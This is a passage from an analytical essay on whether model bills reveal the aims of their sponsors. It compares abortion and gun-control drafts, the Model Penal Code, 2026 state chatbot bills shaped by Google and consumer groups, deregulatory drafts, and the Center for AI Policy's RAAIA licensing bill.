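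The model law's exemption for women was also a good guide to later aims. The National Right to Life Committee (2023) repeated that it rejects criminal penalties for women who have abortions, and pointed to a letter it had organised in May 2022 with more than 70 other anti-abortion groups. Some activists, who call themselves abolitionists, want to prosecute women, so the model law did not represent the aims of everyone opposed to abortion.

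The text also contains a clue to what the NRLC would settle for. In a footnote, Bopp and colleagues say that some states may need exceptions for rape and incest, and supply the wording. By contrast, they offer three versions of the attorney general's power to prosecute, and all three keep that power. Most drafts don't distinguish what their authors prefer from what they would accept, but this one partly does.

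The NRLC's record is shorter than the others because only a few years have passed since June 2022. Americans United for Life (AUL) has a longer record, and *Dobbs* changed the group's tone. Its chief executive, John Mize, has warned against being satisfied with an "overly incremental approach" and called for increasingly strong policy. But its *Pro-Life Model Legislation and Guides* still lists bills on abortion reporting, ultrasounds and tax credits. Someone who read only those titles would underestimate AUL's aims even now.

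### Brady II

The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, which President Clinton signed on November 30, 1993, required background checks on people who bought handguns from licensed dealers. By December 9, a Cleveland newspaper was reporting that Handgun Control, Inc., the advocacy group that had lobbied for the act, was calling for the licensing of all handguns.

The group drafted a bill that became known as Brady II, and Representative Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, introduced it on March 1, 1994. Under the bill, as described in Jacobs and Potter's *Comprehensive Handgun Licensing & Registration* (1998), anyone who wanted to buy a handgun, or receive one as a gift, would need a state licence valid for at most two years. Applicants would have to be at least 21, live in the state, pass a fingerprint-based records check, and take a safety course of at least two hours. Every transfer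 would go into a register. The bill would also limit purchases to one handgun a month and require a special "arsenal" licence to own more than 20 firearms or 1,000 rounds of ammunition.

Richard Aborn, the group's former executive director, told Jacobs and Potter why it had published so much at once. The group had decided that passing small laws one at a time wouldn't do much to reduce gun violence. It also wanted to answer the NRA, which accused it of using each new bill as a step in a "secret plan" to ban all firearms. "We wanted to put all our cards on the table," he said. If so, Brady II was the group's whole agenda rather than an opening bid or a disguise, and the group published it to persuade opponents that nothing worse was coming.

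The Volokh Conspiracy's *Brady II* is a law blog post written after Handgun Control, Inc. had renamed itself the Brady Campaign. It treats the bill as a "roadmap" of the gun control lobby's hopes and asks what Brady III and Brady IV would have contained. It also warns that nothing in the bill would have stopped officials from making the safety test so hard that only expert shooters could pass, though this is a prediction about officials rather than a provision of the bill.

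The post cites statements by the group's leaders that are better evidence of its aims than the bill itself. In 1976 Pete Shields, who chaired the group, told The New Yorker that the aim was to slow handgun sales, then register handguns, and finally make possession illegal for nearly everyone except police, guards, licensed clubs and collectors. In August 1993 The New York Times reported that Sarah Brady, a later chair, wanted a licensing system based on need. According to the post, this would mean that nobody could own a gun unless the local police chief decided that the person needed one.

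Those quotations count against Aborn's account. Brady II had no test of need, although Sarah Brady had spoken in favour of one only months earlier. She may not have convinced her colleagues, or they may have been saving the idea for later. Aborn wasn't a neutral witness, and he gave his explanation in 1998, after he had left. Jacobs and Potter criticise Brady II at length, but they accept that the group didn't seek to prohibit private handgun ownership and contrast it with the Coalition to Ban Handguns, which did.

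We can answer part of this from the group's later record. Schumer introduced a version of the bill in April 1994. It had 13 cosponsors, all Democrats, and ProPublica lists no action after its referral to a subcommittee. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 4300* (1994) names Nancy Pelosi and Barney Frank among the original sponsors, so the bill had some prominent support. Republicans won Congress that November, but Schumer and his allies reintroduced the package in 1995. In May 1997 the group was still calling licensing "a necessity". A month later, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't order state officials to run a federal programme, and Jacobs and Potter concluded that this made Brady II almost certainly unconstitutional as written. Even so, in 2000 the group supported the Million Mom March, whose organisers called for licensing handgun owners and registering their guns.

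The group asked for licensing for at least six years, mostly from a hostile Congress, so licensing was evidently a sincere aim and not something it had put in the bill to trade away.

Its federal priorities then narrowed. The group became the Brady Campaign in 2001, and in Congress it worked mainly to renew the 1994 assault weapons ban, which expired in 2004, and to extend background checks to private sales. In 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, it backed a Senate compromise to require checks at gun shows and for online sales. The proposal did not include licensing or a register, but it still fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The Volokh Conspiracy acknowledges that the group became less bold after 1994 and attributes this to lost elections. That explanation is plausible, since the group supported licensing where it had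 a chance of passing, as in Maryland in 2013.

The forecast of a ban was much less accurate. No Brady III followed, and the group didn't ask Congress to outlaw handguns. In the forecast's favor, the group's legal arm filed a brief in 2008 defending the handgun ban in Washington, D.C., although a group can think the Constitution permits a ban without wanting one everywhere. The group also abandoned Shields's 1981 promise not to seek further controls on rifles and shotguns when it supported the assault weapons ban. Opponents were right that its demands could grow, and those who read Brady II as a plan for licensing and registration predicted the next decade fairly well. But those who read it as a step toward confiscation relied mainly on an interview from 1976.

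### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, which helped write the commercial code, approved its Model Penal Code in 1962 after about ten years of work. The code covers nearly all of criminal law, from the definition of murder to the organisation of parole. Its most influential part replaced a jumble of old terms such as "malice" and "wilfulness" with four states of mind: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

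Herbert Wechsler, the Columbia law professor who led the American Law Institute's work on the Model Penal Code, said the institute wasn't trying to make criminal law uniform, because he expected states with different conditions and opinions to want different laws. He hoped they would use the code to re-examine their own laws. More than thirty states rewrote their criminal codes over the next two decades or so, and most of them borrowed from the model code. Idaho adopted nearly all of it in 1971 but repealed it in 1972, within months of its taking effect.

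States could adopt one part of the code and reject another. The code would have allowed abortion when a doctor believed that the pregnancy gravely threatened the woman's physical or mental health, that the child would have a grave defect, or that the pregnancy resulted from rape or incest. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Roe* in 1973, 14 states, including Georgia, had adopted some form of this provision. The code would also have legalised private homosexual acts between consenting adults. Georgia did not adopt that part and kept a penalty of up to 20 years in prison, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1986.

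Georgia's abortion law gives no reason to think its legislators wanted the rest of the code. The abortion provision also didn't show how far supporters of legal abortion would go. By 1969 activists had founded a national association to repeal abortion laws altogether, which the institute had never proposed. These activists were not the people who had drafted the code, they had a different aim, and the code didn't bind them.

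The American Law Institute did not favour everything in its Model Penal Code. In 1962 it took no position on whether states should have the death penalty, but it wrote a procedure for those that did, and several states borrowed from this when they rewrote their laws in the 1970s. Including this section did not mean that the institute favoured executions. In 2009 the institute withdrew the section because it doubted that states could administer the death penalty even adequately. It has since rewritten other parts of the code, including those on sentencing and sexual assault.

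Opponents mostly fought over single provisions, and I know of no movement that claimed the whole code as its programme.

### What made a draft a good guide

A reader could have best predicted a group's later demands from whether it kept asking for the same provision over the years, whether its other statements agreed with the draft, how much money and work it put into getting the text passed, and whether allied groups supported the draft when doing so required some sacrifice.

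The NRA and ALEC differed in how persistently they repeated their requests. The best reason to believe that Handgun Control wanted licensing is that it kept asking for it. Such repetition is most convincing when a group continues after its prospects have worsened, as Handgun Control did in 1995. But repetition can only show that a group wants what it keeps asking for, not whether it wants more. AUL, for example, promoted clinic rules for years while hoping for far more.

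Nearly all the evidence of AUL's larger aims came from statements outside its draft bills. Its guide to the states set out aims that no one could have inferred from a bill about admitting privileges. When an organisation openly states a larger aim than its drafts contain, a reader should believe the statement. Handgun Control is a harder case because its leaders' remarks conflicted. The organisation's considered and more recent text was a better predictor of its later demands than an old interview with a chairman. Statements also have to come from the organisation being studied, since the Coalition to Ban Handguns' wishes were poor evidence of what Handgun Control wanted.

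Spending is informative only if a reader can connect it to a particular text. The NRLC and its affiliates have spent more than $11 million on federal lobbying since 1998, according to The 19th, but that total doesn't show how much they care about any one clause of a state model bill. AUL's legal work is more telling. On an annual budget of around $3 million, its lawyers testified for their bills and then defended the resulting laws in court. They also filed a brief supporting the Mississippi ban at issue in *Dobbs*, though AUL hadn't written the ban. The laws a group works to defend may be a better guide to its aims than the bills it drafts.

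Support from allies helps show whether a movement shares a draft's goal, which is the last of the four claims involved in inferring a movement's aims from a draft. ALEC's unanimous vote turned out to be weak evidence of shared goals once membership became embarrassing. The letter from more than 70 anti-abortion groups is stronger evidence because the groups publicly opposed part of their own side by signing it, but it concerned only the treatment of women. Bopp and colleagues thanked other organisations for suggestions on the model law but wrote that the NRLC alone was responsible for it.

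Timing also mattered. The NRLC wrote its model law when it expected the main legal barrier to fall, and Handgun Control announced Brady II days after its greatest victory. Both groups had reason to think they could ask for what they wanted, and their drafts were good guides to what they pursued. AUL wrote its clinic rules while *Roe* still stood, and they were a poor guide to its aims. This fits the bargaining model, in which drafters write down their ideal only if they think they can get it. Three cases can't establish a rule, and a group with no hope of success may also write down its ideal because it has nothing to lose. Still, knowing what a group thought it could get when it wrote a draft can help a reader judge whether the draft understates the group's aims.

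## AI model bills from companies, consumer groups and opponents of regulation

Companies, consumer groups and opponents of regulation write AI bills for legislators, as AI safety advocates do. State legislatures were busy with chatbot bills in 2026. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, published that September, counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm that chatbots had allegedly caused, many of them involving children. Google and a coalition of consumer groups both tried to shape the laws that states wrote in response. Opponents of regulation published draft bills that would make it harder for states to regulate AI at all.

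### Google and the chatbot bills

Colorado's governor signed House Bill 26-1263 on May 29, 2026. From January 2027, companies will have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and take steps to keep sexual content away from users they know are minors. Healthier Colorado, a nonprofit that helped write the bill, celebrated the signing in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). But according to NPR, the law excludes 12 categories of chatbot, including products for developers or researchers, customer service bots, products marketed for business productivity, and chatbots built into search engines.

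Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, told NPR that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could claim the developer exemption and that Google's Gemini could claim the one for search engines. The developer exemption seems unlikely to cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets to everyone. The search engine exemption seems more likely to cover Gemini, at least when people use it through Google's search page.

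NPR's evidence that Google was behind the Colorado bill comes mainly from two people it didn't name. One said Healthier Colorado had worked on the bill with Google. The other, a Republican state lawmaker, said a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" the bill and asked the lawmaker to sponsor it. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using chatbots, spoke on the record. She said Senator John Carson, one of the sponsors, told her that a technology lobbyist had approached him about the bill, but that he wouldn't say which company the lobbyist worked for. Carson didn't respond to NPR.

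The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reports that parents and advocates go further, regarding it as "a bill written by Google lobbyists". Everything NPR's interviewees described could be accurate even if that claim is false, since a company can work on a bill and look for sponsors without writing most of it.

Google did not respond when The Colorado Sun asked about the bill in February for *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). Representative Sean Camacho, another sponsor, told the newspaper that he had incorporated parts of other states' laws. States with such laws already included California, Maine and New York. Defending the exemptions, he told NPR that the bill was about chatbots that groom children or talk them into self-harm, and had to leave room for commercial uses such as insurance, theme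 parks and search engines.

Lawmakers, lawyers and advocates told NPR that chatbot bills in at least 10 states contained similar language. NPR doesn't describe a systematic comparison of the texts. Brown and ACLU researchers have matched the text of AI bills, but their collection ends in April 2025, so it can't show whether the figure is right.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but differed in some ways that suited companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills limited people's ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Their wording might also let a company escape the rules on children if it suspected, but didn't know, that a user was a minor.

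Transformer took the similar exemptions as a sign that somebody had coordinated the bills. The dates give this some support. Hawaii's committees heard their bill on February 10 and Colorado's sponsors introduced theirs on February 19, so neither bill could have started as a copy of the law Oregon passed in March, but the drafters might have copied Oregon's bill while it was pending. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but neither the company nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions.

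Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, said he hadn't seen any model bill. He said Google negotiates with lawmakers one provision at a time and has been "consistent on what they want to see". He had an obvious reason to play down Google's role, but his account would also explain the pattern. If a company asks for the same exemption in six states, it can get six similar exemptions without circulating a complete draft.

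### What Google asked for in Hawaii

The best evidence of Google's aims is its own public testimony on Hawaii's Senate Bill 3001, which appears in the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google supported the bill but asked for a page and a half of amendments. The original text covered chatbots built into other products, and Google wanted to exempt them, citing its own Maps and Docs as examples. It also wanted the reminder that a user is talking to an AI to appear every three hours instead of every hour. It asked the committees to cover only people with accounts, give companies a year to prepare, and delete a clause that it said would let private citizens sue.

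The committees then made several changes along these lines. According to the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), they changed the interval to three hours, revised the definition of a covered service and delayed the main provisions until July 2027. They also deleted a duty to keep chatbots from producing suicidal content, calling it "duplicative". Google had asked them to delete what appears to be the same clause for the same reason. By March, Hawaii was one of five states where Transformer had found an exemption for chatbots inside other services.

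The committees' report doesn't credit Google, and says that some of the amendments would bring Hawaii into line with other states. The committees also granted two requests from the state's consumer protection office by restricting the use of minors' data and making any violation an unfair or deceptive practice. Governor Green (2026) told legislators in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* that he had signed the final version on July 14.

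As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) looked much like what Google wanted in Hawaii. It excluded any chatbot that was a feature of another program, used the three-hour interval and left enforcement to the attorney general. This fits what NPR's unnamed sources said but doesn't prove it, because California and New York already used three hours, and the Colorado bill protected users in general, not just account holders.

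The original Colorado bill had six exclusions, and NPR counted 12 in the law. The law may not exempt more chatbots, though, since an exclusion for features of other programs could already cover chatbots in video games and social media apps. The first text required "reasonable measures" to protect minors from sexual content, while the law requires "technically feasible" ones, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, told NPR that companies would get to say what is feasible. But the legislature also added a duty to estimate users' ages. Bagchi had objected to the Hawaii bill partly because it might force companies to verify ages, so it is unlikely that all his members would have asked for this duty.

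Google could support these bills without wanting regulation. On the earlier line, where current law is at 0 and stricter laws have higher numbers, a company whose ideal is 0 would normally oppose every bill. But if it expects the legislature to pass a law at 6, it has good reason to help write one at 2. Google told Hawaii's senators that it wanted a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry, and described safeguards that Gemini already had. Google may be sincere, but complying with such a floor also costs less for a company that already meets it than for a competitor that doesn't.

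Not everyone in the industry agreed with Google. In March, NetChoice (2026), a trade group that The Tech Oversight Project says Google helps fund, opposed the Hawaii bill because of its privacy rules, reporting duties and penalties.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Consumer groups published a much stricter model bill in January 2026. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The table compares it with Colorado's bill as introduced.

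| | Colorado bill | People-First Chatbot Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those open to the public, apart from six categories | Any automated system that simulates conversation |
| Who gets the main protections | Minors | Users of all ages |
| Reminders in a long conversation | Every three hours, if a user might be misled | Every hour |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | Attorney general, district attorneys, municipalities and, for some sections, users |
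| Money at stake | Penalty of $1,000 per violation | Users can claim $5,000 or more per privacy violation |

The privacy section would bar companies from selling users' chats or using them to target advertising. Companies couldn't train models on minors' chats, and could train on adults' chats only with their explicit consent. If a company used 1,000 people's chats for advertising and all of them sued, it could owe at least $5 million.

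The section on liability goes further and would make a company pay for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Lawyers call this rule strict liability. Suppose a company tests its chatbot thoroughly, but the chatbot still gives a user bad medical advice and he is hurt. He would only have to show that the chatbot caused his injury, whereas an ordinary negligence rule would also require him to show that the company had been careless.

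Ben Winters, one of the three drafters, made the bill sound milder than it is. In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), he said that companies that don't sell people's data or use it for targeted advertising "don't have anything to worry about", but under the bill those companies would still be liable for injuries. The bill's text is a better guide to the group's aims here than his statement, although drafters' public statements are often a good guide.

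The People-First bill and the Colorado bill share a clause almost word for word. Both forbid companies to use "any term, letter, or phrase in the advertising, interface, or outputs" implying that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, and both then list health care, law, accounting and financial planning in the same order. The consumer groups published their text a month before Colorado's sponsors introduced theirs, so the sponsors could have copied it. But Winters and colleagues say they used existing legislative language where they could, so both bills may have borrowed from an earlier one. A text-matching program could therefore link the Colorado bill, which critics attribute to Google, with the consumer groups' model, even though the shared clause doesn't show which side the bill's drafters were on.

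The drafters left some decisions to legislators by putting them in square brackets. For example, a state could require parental consent for users under 13 or for everyone under 18, and could choose which official writes the rules. The clauses on strict liability and the right to sue have no brackets, which is some evidence that the groups care more about them, although most of the brackets mark details that vary from state to state.

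More than 70 organisations had endorsed the model by February, including National Nurses United, Oxfam America and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Such varied support shows that demand for stricter chatbot rules goes well beyond three advocacy groups, though not every endorser would necessarily insist on strict liability. The National Farmers Union, which also signed, may have had no particular view on how courts should handle injuries from chatbots.

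By then legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on the model, and its authors were talking to lawmakers in eight other states. On October 19 a New Jersey Assembly committee voted to advance another bill based on it, A5607, after one of the authors testified in favor. EPIC reported that A5607 included both the privacy rules and the liability system. A committee vote is an early step, and New Jersey passes very few of its many bills. Still, legislators in at least three states had sponsored versions of the People-First bill within ten months, while no member of Congress sponsored RAAIA.

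### Drafts from opponents of regulation

ALEC published a toolkit of seven model policies on AI in March 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026), ALEC favours light regulation and warns that broad licensing regimes or duties that vary with risk could keep new companies out of the market and slow software development.

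One of the seven is the Right to Compute Act, which covers cloud computing and data centres. It protects only lawful uses, so a state could still punish someone who used a computer to commit fraud. Restrictions must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, a test much like the strict scrutiny that American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech.

Suppose a state agency required a permit to train any large AI model. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon would probably count as a compelling interest. But a company could argue that the agency should have required safety tests instead, or covered only models with some knowledge of biology, and the permit rule might well fail. The act would therefore allow regulation but require the state to justify it. It would bind agencies more firmly than the legislature, which can normally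 override its own earlier statutes. A legislature that later wanted permits could write an exception, so the act is partly a statement of principle.

Other opponents of regulation wrote drafts for Congress. Brian Chau wrote one with Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Van Linberg in response to California's Senate Bill 1047, and announced it in his newsletter, From the New World. He argued that stopping the California bill wasn't enough and that Congress should make state laws like it illegal. The draft would also have courts presume that anyone who used a model to hurt another person was responsible for the harm, unless the user could show that a failure of the model had caused it.

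Chau was unusually open about tactics. The draft used language from a bipartisan Senate document to attract the broadest possible coalition. It left states free to regulate particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or medicine, because existing industries would have opposed a broader bill and because the authors' priority, he said, was the freedom to do research and publish it. His explanation shows only that they didn't think state rules on medical AI were worth fighting, though someone who had read only the text might have concluded that they approved of them.

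The following year Ball published his own draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It proposed that Congress block state rules on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years, to the extent that they regulate how developers build and release AI models. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI and the people who use it.

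In exchange, Ball's draft would require any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and when it would stop training or deploying a model. It would have to address risks including a model that escapes its developer's control and causes more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. A developer of a chatbot with 25 million monthly users, some of whom might be minors, would also have to publish the principles that govern the chatbot's behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

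This is very different from simply outlawing bills like SB 1047. Ball may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that Congress wouldn't block state laws without offering something in return. Either way, someone who took the earlier draft as his complete programme would have missed his willingness to require safety frameworks. In his statement of principles, he says that detailed regulation is wrong for a technology that is "still nascent", which leaves room for him to support more of it later.

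The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in 2026 also included a three-year freeze. They may have borrowed the idea, but the matching length is weak evidence of that, and many people in Washington were proposing to limit state AI laws.

### Exemptions and headline demands

When a company quietly promotes a bill, the exemptions are often the best clue to what the company wants. A company could support a rule on suicide prompts because it cares about children or just because it wants to avoid a stricter law. An exemption for chatbots inside other products is a better clue. It does little to win over worried parents and gives critics something to attack, so whoever added it probably wanted it. It can be hard to tell who that was. Camacho gave a plausible reason for wanting exemptions himself, and in Colorado the case against Google depends heavily on unnamed sources. In Hawaii,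 however, Google asked for the exemption in writing.

A group that publishes a draft to persuade people tends to display its main demand prominently. The consumer groups listed product liability first among their bill's highlights, and ALEC named its act after the right it would create. Omissions from such a draft are harder to interpret, as Chau's explanation shows. A bill can also be meant both to persuade and to pass. The groups behind the People-First bill wanted publicity and also worked hard to get it passed.

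People who read the AI safety drafts as a movement's programme should read these drafts the same way. Chilson argued that a bill shows how far its authors will go. If it also shows how far their allies will go, then the People-First bill would show that the farmers' union accepts strict liability, and the Right to Compute Act would represent the views of everyone who opposes AI regulation, including Ball. Ball could fairly object that his own draft would require things that ALEC's light-touch approach seems to rule out. ALEC would have less reason to object to being judged by its model bills, because its board formally adopts them.

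A broader inference looks safer on licensing. ALEC's toolkit warns against licensing, and Ball's draft says that ordinary lawsuits are a better way to govern AI than licences. Because the two texts differ on safety frameworks, their agreement about licensing is better evidence of what opponents of regulation think than either text would be alone. The same test could work for RAAIA's permit rule if people who disagreed with CAIP about other things had also asked for permits.

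## The AI safety drafts and what their authors said about them

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put RAAIA on its website in March 2024 and announced it to the press on April 9. Its *Release* (2024) listed a new federal agency, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers among the key provisions, so CAIP advertised much of what later alarmed its opponents.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the bill section by section and quoted many of its clauses. He wants the government to regulate frontier AI, so he had little reason to make the bill look harsher than it was. He is an imperfect guide, though, because he skipped two sections on rulemaking, had Google's chatbot Gemini summarise them, and looked properly at one only after Chilson posted an extract.

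### What RAAIA would have done

RAAIA would have created the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would have appointed its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials couldn't own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier AI company in the previous three years, and they couldn't lobby for three years after leaving.

The agency would sort AI models into four levels of concern. At first, a model would be low-concern if its final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer would face no restrictions. Above that threshold, the developer would have to register a training plan in advance, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks. A model would be high-concern if it reached such a score, was at or near the frontier, or had a capability that could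 pose a major security risk.

High-concern models needed permits. A company training such a model to succeed its best chatbot would need four: one for the particular collection of chips, one to train the model, one to possess the weights (the numbers that training produces), and one to release a specific version to specific users. To add a feature it hadn't listed, the company would have to apply again. Mowshowitz couldn't tell what counted as a feature, though Gemini's output suggested that a button for clearing the chat history might.

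To get a training permit, a company would have to describe the most capable model it intended to build, explain why that was safe, predict how the model's abilities would develop, and say how it would stop the model from escaping during training. Three randomly chosen human "AI Judges" would score each application within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

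The bill didn't set a passing score. The panel could also consider the applicant's reputation and willingness to carry out its plans, so a company that met every written requirement might still be refused. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use this discretion to favour insiders. The discretion also limits what anyone can learn about CAIP's aims from the text, because the agency could have approved nearly every application or almost none, depending on its administrator. Chilson thought the bill exposed how far its backers would go, but it left the agency to decide how strict permits would be.

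The drafters were a little clearer about the highest level, "extremely high-concern" models. The agency would have twelve months to define them and thirty months to set requirements for deploying them. It would consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the model was "robustly aligned" (would reliably do what people intended). It would also consider whether the model was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no model dangerous enough for this category could meet such tests any time soon. If he was right, RAAIA was a licensing scheme for most frontier models and close to a ban on the most dangerous ones.

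Under some of the rules, the government would keep a register of high-performance AI hardware. In Reason, Chilson quotes a clause that would make it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" a covered chip without the right form.

The civil liability rules were severe. Victims and public officials could sue, courts could award punitive damages, and developers would face strict liability, with exceptions for honest mistakes. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. Liability was also "joint and several", so if two companies together caused a $10 million loss and one went bankrupt, the victim could collect all $10 million from the other.

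The most serious crimes carried 10 to 25 years in prison. They included defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency had refused a permit, and knowingly lying on an application. But using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company would therefore risk less by never applying than by applying, being turned down and going ahead anyway. Someone who cared a lot about the exact penalties would probably have noticed this, so the sentence lengths are weak evidence of what CAIP wanted. CAIP's decision to include criminal penalties at all is better evidence, since it listed them in its announcement.

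Finally, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Chilson adds that the government could destroy hardware and software, send guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI.

### Where Chilson and CAIP disagreed

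In a July 2024 letter to Reason, Green-Lowe disputed three of Chilson's claims. One was that the new agency would govern "a wide range of AI systems, from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. The clause that Mowshowitz describes names weather forecasting, along with self-driving cars, search engines and several other uses, whose developers would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz interprets the clause as exempting specialised systems, but their developers would apparently still have had to file the form. Green-Lowe's reply leaves out this requirement, and Chilson's description doesn't mention how light it was.

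The second disagreement was about open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and change. Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false and said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. The bill does include both provisions, but neither of them rebuts Chilson's claim about tracking users.

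As Mowshowitz describes the draft, the agency had to weigh the risks of each open-source frontier model against its benefits, with no automatic decision either way. Developers would score better if they knew who their users were, so Chilson's "must" seems too strong. But Mowshowitz thought that open models would fail five of the original eight tests for deployment, because a developer that has given away a model's weights can't monitor the model, shut it down or stop others from altering it. He concluded, with approval, that open release of a high-concern model would be illegal if the agency took its own tests seriously. That goes further than the tracking duty Chilson complained about.

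They also disagreed about emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without the president. Green-Lowe said that emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Mowshowitz's review doesn't settle this, because he describes only emergencies that the president declares. The bill could have contained both figures if, for example, an administrator's order lasted two months and the president could extend it to six. In that case Chilson would have been wrong about what the administrator could do alone. Green-Lowe's version is more specific and he ran the group that wrote the bill, but he had an obvious motive to play down the power. Even on his account, the administrator could act for two months without the president's approval. His letter also didn't mention that a presidential emergency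 could last a year.

Chilson also claimed, and the letter didn't address, that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule and bars the agency from then issuing one that is substantially the same. "Exempt" is too strong, because RAAIA would have let urgent rules take effect without the usual 60-day wait but expressly kept Congress's power to cancel them. However, the bill would also have treated a rule as new if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. If Congress cancelled a rule with a $1 million fine, the administrator could presumably bring it back with a $1.2 million fine. Mowshowitz said that Chilson "has a strong point" about this clause and wanted it deleted.

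Chilson was also right that the bill made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. It gave only stricter rules extra protection in court. A court could weaken or set one aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so wouldn't pose major security risks or that the administrator had exceeded his authority.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, was less accurate. He said the severability clause came close to saying that AI was too scary for the government to follow the Constitution. A severability clause sets out what happens to the rest of a law when a court strikes down part of it. Under this one, courts would rewrite the unconstitutional part to reduce security risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Asking judges to rewrite a statute is odd, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was legal, but the Constitution plainly still came first.

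### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz listed eleven ideas at the core of RAAIA and strongly agreed with seven, including permits and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defied the rules. He was less sure about giving an agency so much discretion and about the emergency powers, although he couldn't think of a better way to stop a dangerous AI project in an emergency. He agreed with strict civil liability in principle but thought the bill probably took it too far. He was undecided on the eleventh idea, that the government should create a new agency instead of using an existing one.

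His main complaint, about what he called the price, was that the threshold of 10²⁴ operations was too low and that many of the scoring factors should have been fixed requirements. He didn't want a company to spend heavily on a model, try to score well on every factor, and then wait to find out whether it could go ahead.

He also gave some idea of which parts he expected CAIP to fight for. He said that compromise on liability would be wise and added, in roughly these words, that asking for too much "is the way of model bills". He seems to have read the liability rules as partly an opening bid. But he thought the overall design was deliberate and that its drafters were "choosing very carefully to do a specific thing". A sympathetic reader could therefore conclude that CAIP sincerely wanted the permit system but would negotiate over how severe particular clauses were.

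On LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* suggested another explanation, that CAIP was preparing for a crisis so that it would have a serious bill ready when politicians suddenly wanted one. If so, the strict draft is a sincere statement of what CAIP would want after a disaster, even though it had no chance in 2024.

Another commenter thought the bill was much too ambitious to be realistic. They estimated that it contained at least 50 measures that no federal law had tried before, probably for good reason in each case. CAIP might have included so many because it didn't expect the text to pass as written, or because it lacked experience. Mowshowitz had asked an acquaintance who works on unrelated political causes to read the bill. The acquaintance found it very professional, called it "a very good v1", and objected mainly to setting up a separate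 agency.

A third commenter wrote approvingly that the whole point of the bill was to halt fast progress in AI. Chilson suspected the same aim, but the commenter had not helped write the bill and admitted to not having read it.

### What changed in 2025

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released RAIA on April 29, 2025. This table compares the provisions it announced with those of RAAIA.

| | RAAIA, April 2024 | RAIA, April 2025 |
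|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Registration and testing above 10²⁴ operations, permits for high-concern models | Only makers of the largest general-purpose systems; exempts those spending less than $1 billion on training |
| Narrow AI, such as weather models | Fast-track form | Exempt if its applications are limited |
| Regulator | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Frontier AI Administration |
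| Permits | Hardware, training, weights, deployment | Deployment; announcement doesn't mention the others |
| Safety checks | Panels score applications and can require outside audits | Independent auditors certify safeguards, then the agency reviews the audits |
| Hardware | Permits and a register of chips | Minimum security standards and customer checks at data centres |
| Civil liability | Duty of care, strict liability, punitive damages | A standard of care and clear rules on damages |
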